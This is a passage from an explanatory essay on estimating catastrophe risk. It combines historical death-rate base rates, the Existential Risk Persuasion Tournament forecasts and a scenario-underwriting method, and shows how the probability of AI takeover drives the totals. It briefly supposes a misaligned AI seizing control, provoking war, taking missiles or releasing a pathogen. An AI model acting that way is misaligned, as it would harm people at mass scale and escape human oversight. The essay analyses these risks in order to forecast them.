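The next table repeats the calculation at other thresholds. It uses Steinhardt's rates of 8% a year for events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity and 2% a year for at least 1%. For thresholds above 10%, it extends his curve, where events five times as large are a fifth as frequent. The value of q is the same in every row because a takeover that kills many people might well kill nearly everyone.

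| Share of humanity that dies, at least | Without takeover | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 1% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.9% | 58.1% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 0–1.5% | 0.1–1.6% | 1–2.5% | 10–11.4% |
| Nearly everyone | 0–0.8% | 0.1–0.9% | 1–1.8% | 10–10.7% |

At a threshold of 0.1% of humanity, or about 8 million deaths, two people whose estimates of AI takeover differ a hundredfold get total probabilities half a percentage point apart, so it is more useful for them to debate wars and epidemics. At a threshold of 10%, the same disagreement about takeover can more than double the total.

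The last two rows have ranges because no event on the list killed more than 27% of humanity. The upper figures assume that the curve continues unchanged, and the lower figures assume that it drops to almost nothing before it reaches half of humanity. If a forecaster puts the probability of takeover at 10%, almost all of the extinction estimate comes from that judgement. At 0.1%, the estimate ranges from 0.1% to 0.9% depending on the choice of curve, and neither the right curve nor the probability of takeover can be determined from the data.

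The rates for smaller events may also be out of date. No event has killed 1% of humanity within a decade since the Second World War. At the old rate of 2% a year, a gap this long would have about a 20% chance of happening, so that rate could still be right, but a forecaster could reasonably use a lower one.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to collect forecasts for both kinds of harm is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The five-year limit is stricter than Steinhardt's ten-year limit and might exclude the Plague of Justinian, which lasted eight years.

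| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | about 2% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI.

These medians could serve as values for q once they are converted to 25-year chances. If the risk were spread evenly up to 2100, a 12% chance would be about 4% over 25 years, and a 2% chance would be about 0.7%. The worked example's total would then be 11% or 8%, respectively. An even spread is hard to justify because the risk depends on when capable systems arrive. The medians may also include wars or epidemics that people cause with AI, which the doubling already covers.

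Participants relied heavily on base rates when forecasting disease. Williams, who wrote up these results with the institute, reports that teams most often started from a 0.3% to 0.35% annual chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. That implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. The teams gave reasons to go higher, such as travel and ageing populations, and reasons to go lower, such as vaccines and antibiotics, but often didn't weigh them against each other. The median forecasts were below the historical figure, so most participants apparently thought the risk had fallen.

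A base rate can depend heavily on two or three cases. Steinhardt's list has three epidemics of this size since 1500, a rate of about 0.6% a year, but two of them struck Mexico soon after the Spanish arrived. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics came from diseases that reached people with no immunity to them. It argued that in today's connected world, deaths on that scale would require a new human pathogen, not just an old one in a new place. Without the two Mexican epidemics, the rate is about 0.2%.

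For most questions about biological weapons, teams counted only confirmed attacks of the required size and got a base rate of zero. They then had to rest their forecasts on arguments about how easy it would be to make a dangerous pathogen and why anyone would use it.

Experts gave a higher probability than superforecasters did to pathogens killing huge numbers of people, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and bioweapons. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their totals with their estimates for each route. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. The totals don't show which explanation is right. The sample was also small and unrepresentative, since only seven biology experts completed the final survey and the organisers had recruited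 some experts through groups that work on existential risk.

### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

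The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. Being right about how fast AI improves therefore doesn't show that the experts are also right about AI catastrophe, including whether AI will seek control.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The result somewhat supports starting from a base rate, but only where one exists. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

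### Scenario writing and underwriting

*Dark Speculation* proposes a more structured way to estimate harms that have no historical record. Carpenter and colleagues base it on a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario is specific enough for an insurer to work out which buildings and workers it insures in the area.

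That exercise asks mainly what the attack would cost. The proposal for AI also asks how likely each scenario is:

1. One team writes a detailed scenario, including points at which somebody could have prevented the disaster.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly probability and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for kinds of event that have already occurred.
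4. The organisers combine the two sets of estimates, publish them with the scenario, and start again with a new one.

For one observed and one imagined kind of catastrophe, the combined estimate is

expected loss per year = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂

where λ is the yearly rate, ξ is the average loss, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for observed and imagined events. As in the worked example, anyone can see how much comes from each part.

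The writers and underwriters work separately so that vivid details don't raise the underwriters' probability estimates. The underwriters can assign a probability close to zero even when a writer has described the end of the world in convincing detail.

Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst underestimates losses by skipping this exercise. If the analyst would have thought of the imagined event anyway with probability π, the estimate is too low by (1 − π)λ₂ξ₂ on average. For an event with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year, an analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would miss 800 of those deaths on average. However, this formula measures the error against the underwriters' own estimate, and the model assumes that their mistakes about losses average out to zero. If the true chance were 0.001% a year, the event would cause 10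 expected deaths a year, and an analyst who never thought of it would be closer to the truth than the underwriters with their estimate of 1,000.

The paper concedes that an estimate for a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be checked against real events. It also warns that a misaligned AI system might choose an action nobody had written down, and therefore suggests keeping some scenarios private. Outsiders couldn't check the estimates for those scenarios.

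### What would count as checking it

Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to test the method is to use it and see whether it helps managers and policymakers. But people can find an estimate useful even when it is wrong. Accuracy is hard to check because forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right and have few good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

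Some parts of the process are easier to check. For example, two groups of underwriters could estimate the same scenario independently. If their probabilities differ a hundredfold, neither estimate deserves much trust. If they agree closely, they could still share a mistake.

The forecast could also include many smaller events that might happen soon. If underwriters give 300 such scenarios an average chance of 1% a year, about three should happen each year. If those estimates were right and the events were independent, the chance of none happening in two years would be only 0.2%, so two years without any would mean the estimates were almost certainly too high. Accurate estimates for small events would make the underwriters more credible in general, but wouldn't show that their estimate for AI takeover was right.

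Two teams could write scenarios independently to estimate how many the writers miss. Suppose one team writes 50 distinct scenarios, the other writes 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team has found half of the second team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together have missed about 30. Teams with similar backgrounds would produce more of the same scenarios, which would make the estimated total too low. Investigators could also check how many real incidents matched a scenario written beforehand.

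### Counting the same harm twice

Forecasters can easily count an AI-assisted war twice, once in the higher rate of wars and again in a general estimate for "AI catastrophe". Suppose that estimate is 10%, and half of it consists of wars that people start with AI's help. That leaves 5% to add for takeover, for a total of 12%. Adding the full 10% would give 16.6%. Steinhardt's 15% avoids double counting only because he left the historical part unadjusted. Doubling the rate of wars and then adding his 10 points for AI would count some of AI's effect twice.

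To prevent this, a forecaster can sort events by who starts them. Wars and epidemics that people start belong in the adjusted record, however much AI helps, and those that a misaligned AI starts to gain control belong in q. Imagined scenarios can also overlap. If an AI system provokes a war in one scenario and seizes a country's missiles in another, a single event could fit both, and adding their probabilities would give too high a total.

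Double counting can also happen within the record. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, found 12 years in the past century in which a pandemic killed more than 0.0118% of humanity, the equivalent of about a million people in 2029. But those 12 years came from only four pandemics. Four pandemics in 100 years imply a 33.5% chance of at least one in the next ten years. Treating the 12 years as separate pandemics would give 72%.

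### Multipliers and totals

A multiplier should apply only to the kinds of event that AI affects. Doubling the whole 0.2% in the worked example gives 9.5% instead of 7.4%. That would be right if all events of this size were epidemics, but the forecaster would have to justify that assumption. At lower thresholds the record also includes natural disasters such as earthquakes, so a multiplier for AI that helps people fight wars shouldn't apply to the whole record.

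Publishing only the total hides how much of it has any support. Suppose two forecasters both publish 8.3%. One thinks AI will double wars and epidemics and gives takeover a 1% chance. The other thinks AI will have no effect on wars or epidemics and gives takeover a 3.6% chance. If researchers proved that takeover was impossible, the first forecast would fall to 7.4% and the second to 4.9%. A government that saw only the 8.3% couldn't tell that the first forecaster would want to spend most of the money on preventing wars and epidemics, while the second would have a stronger case for research on misaligned AI.
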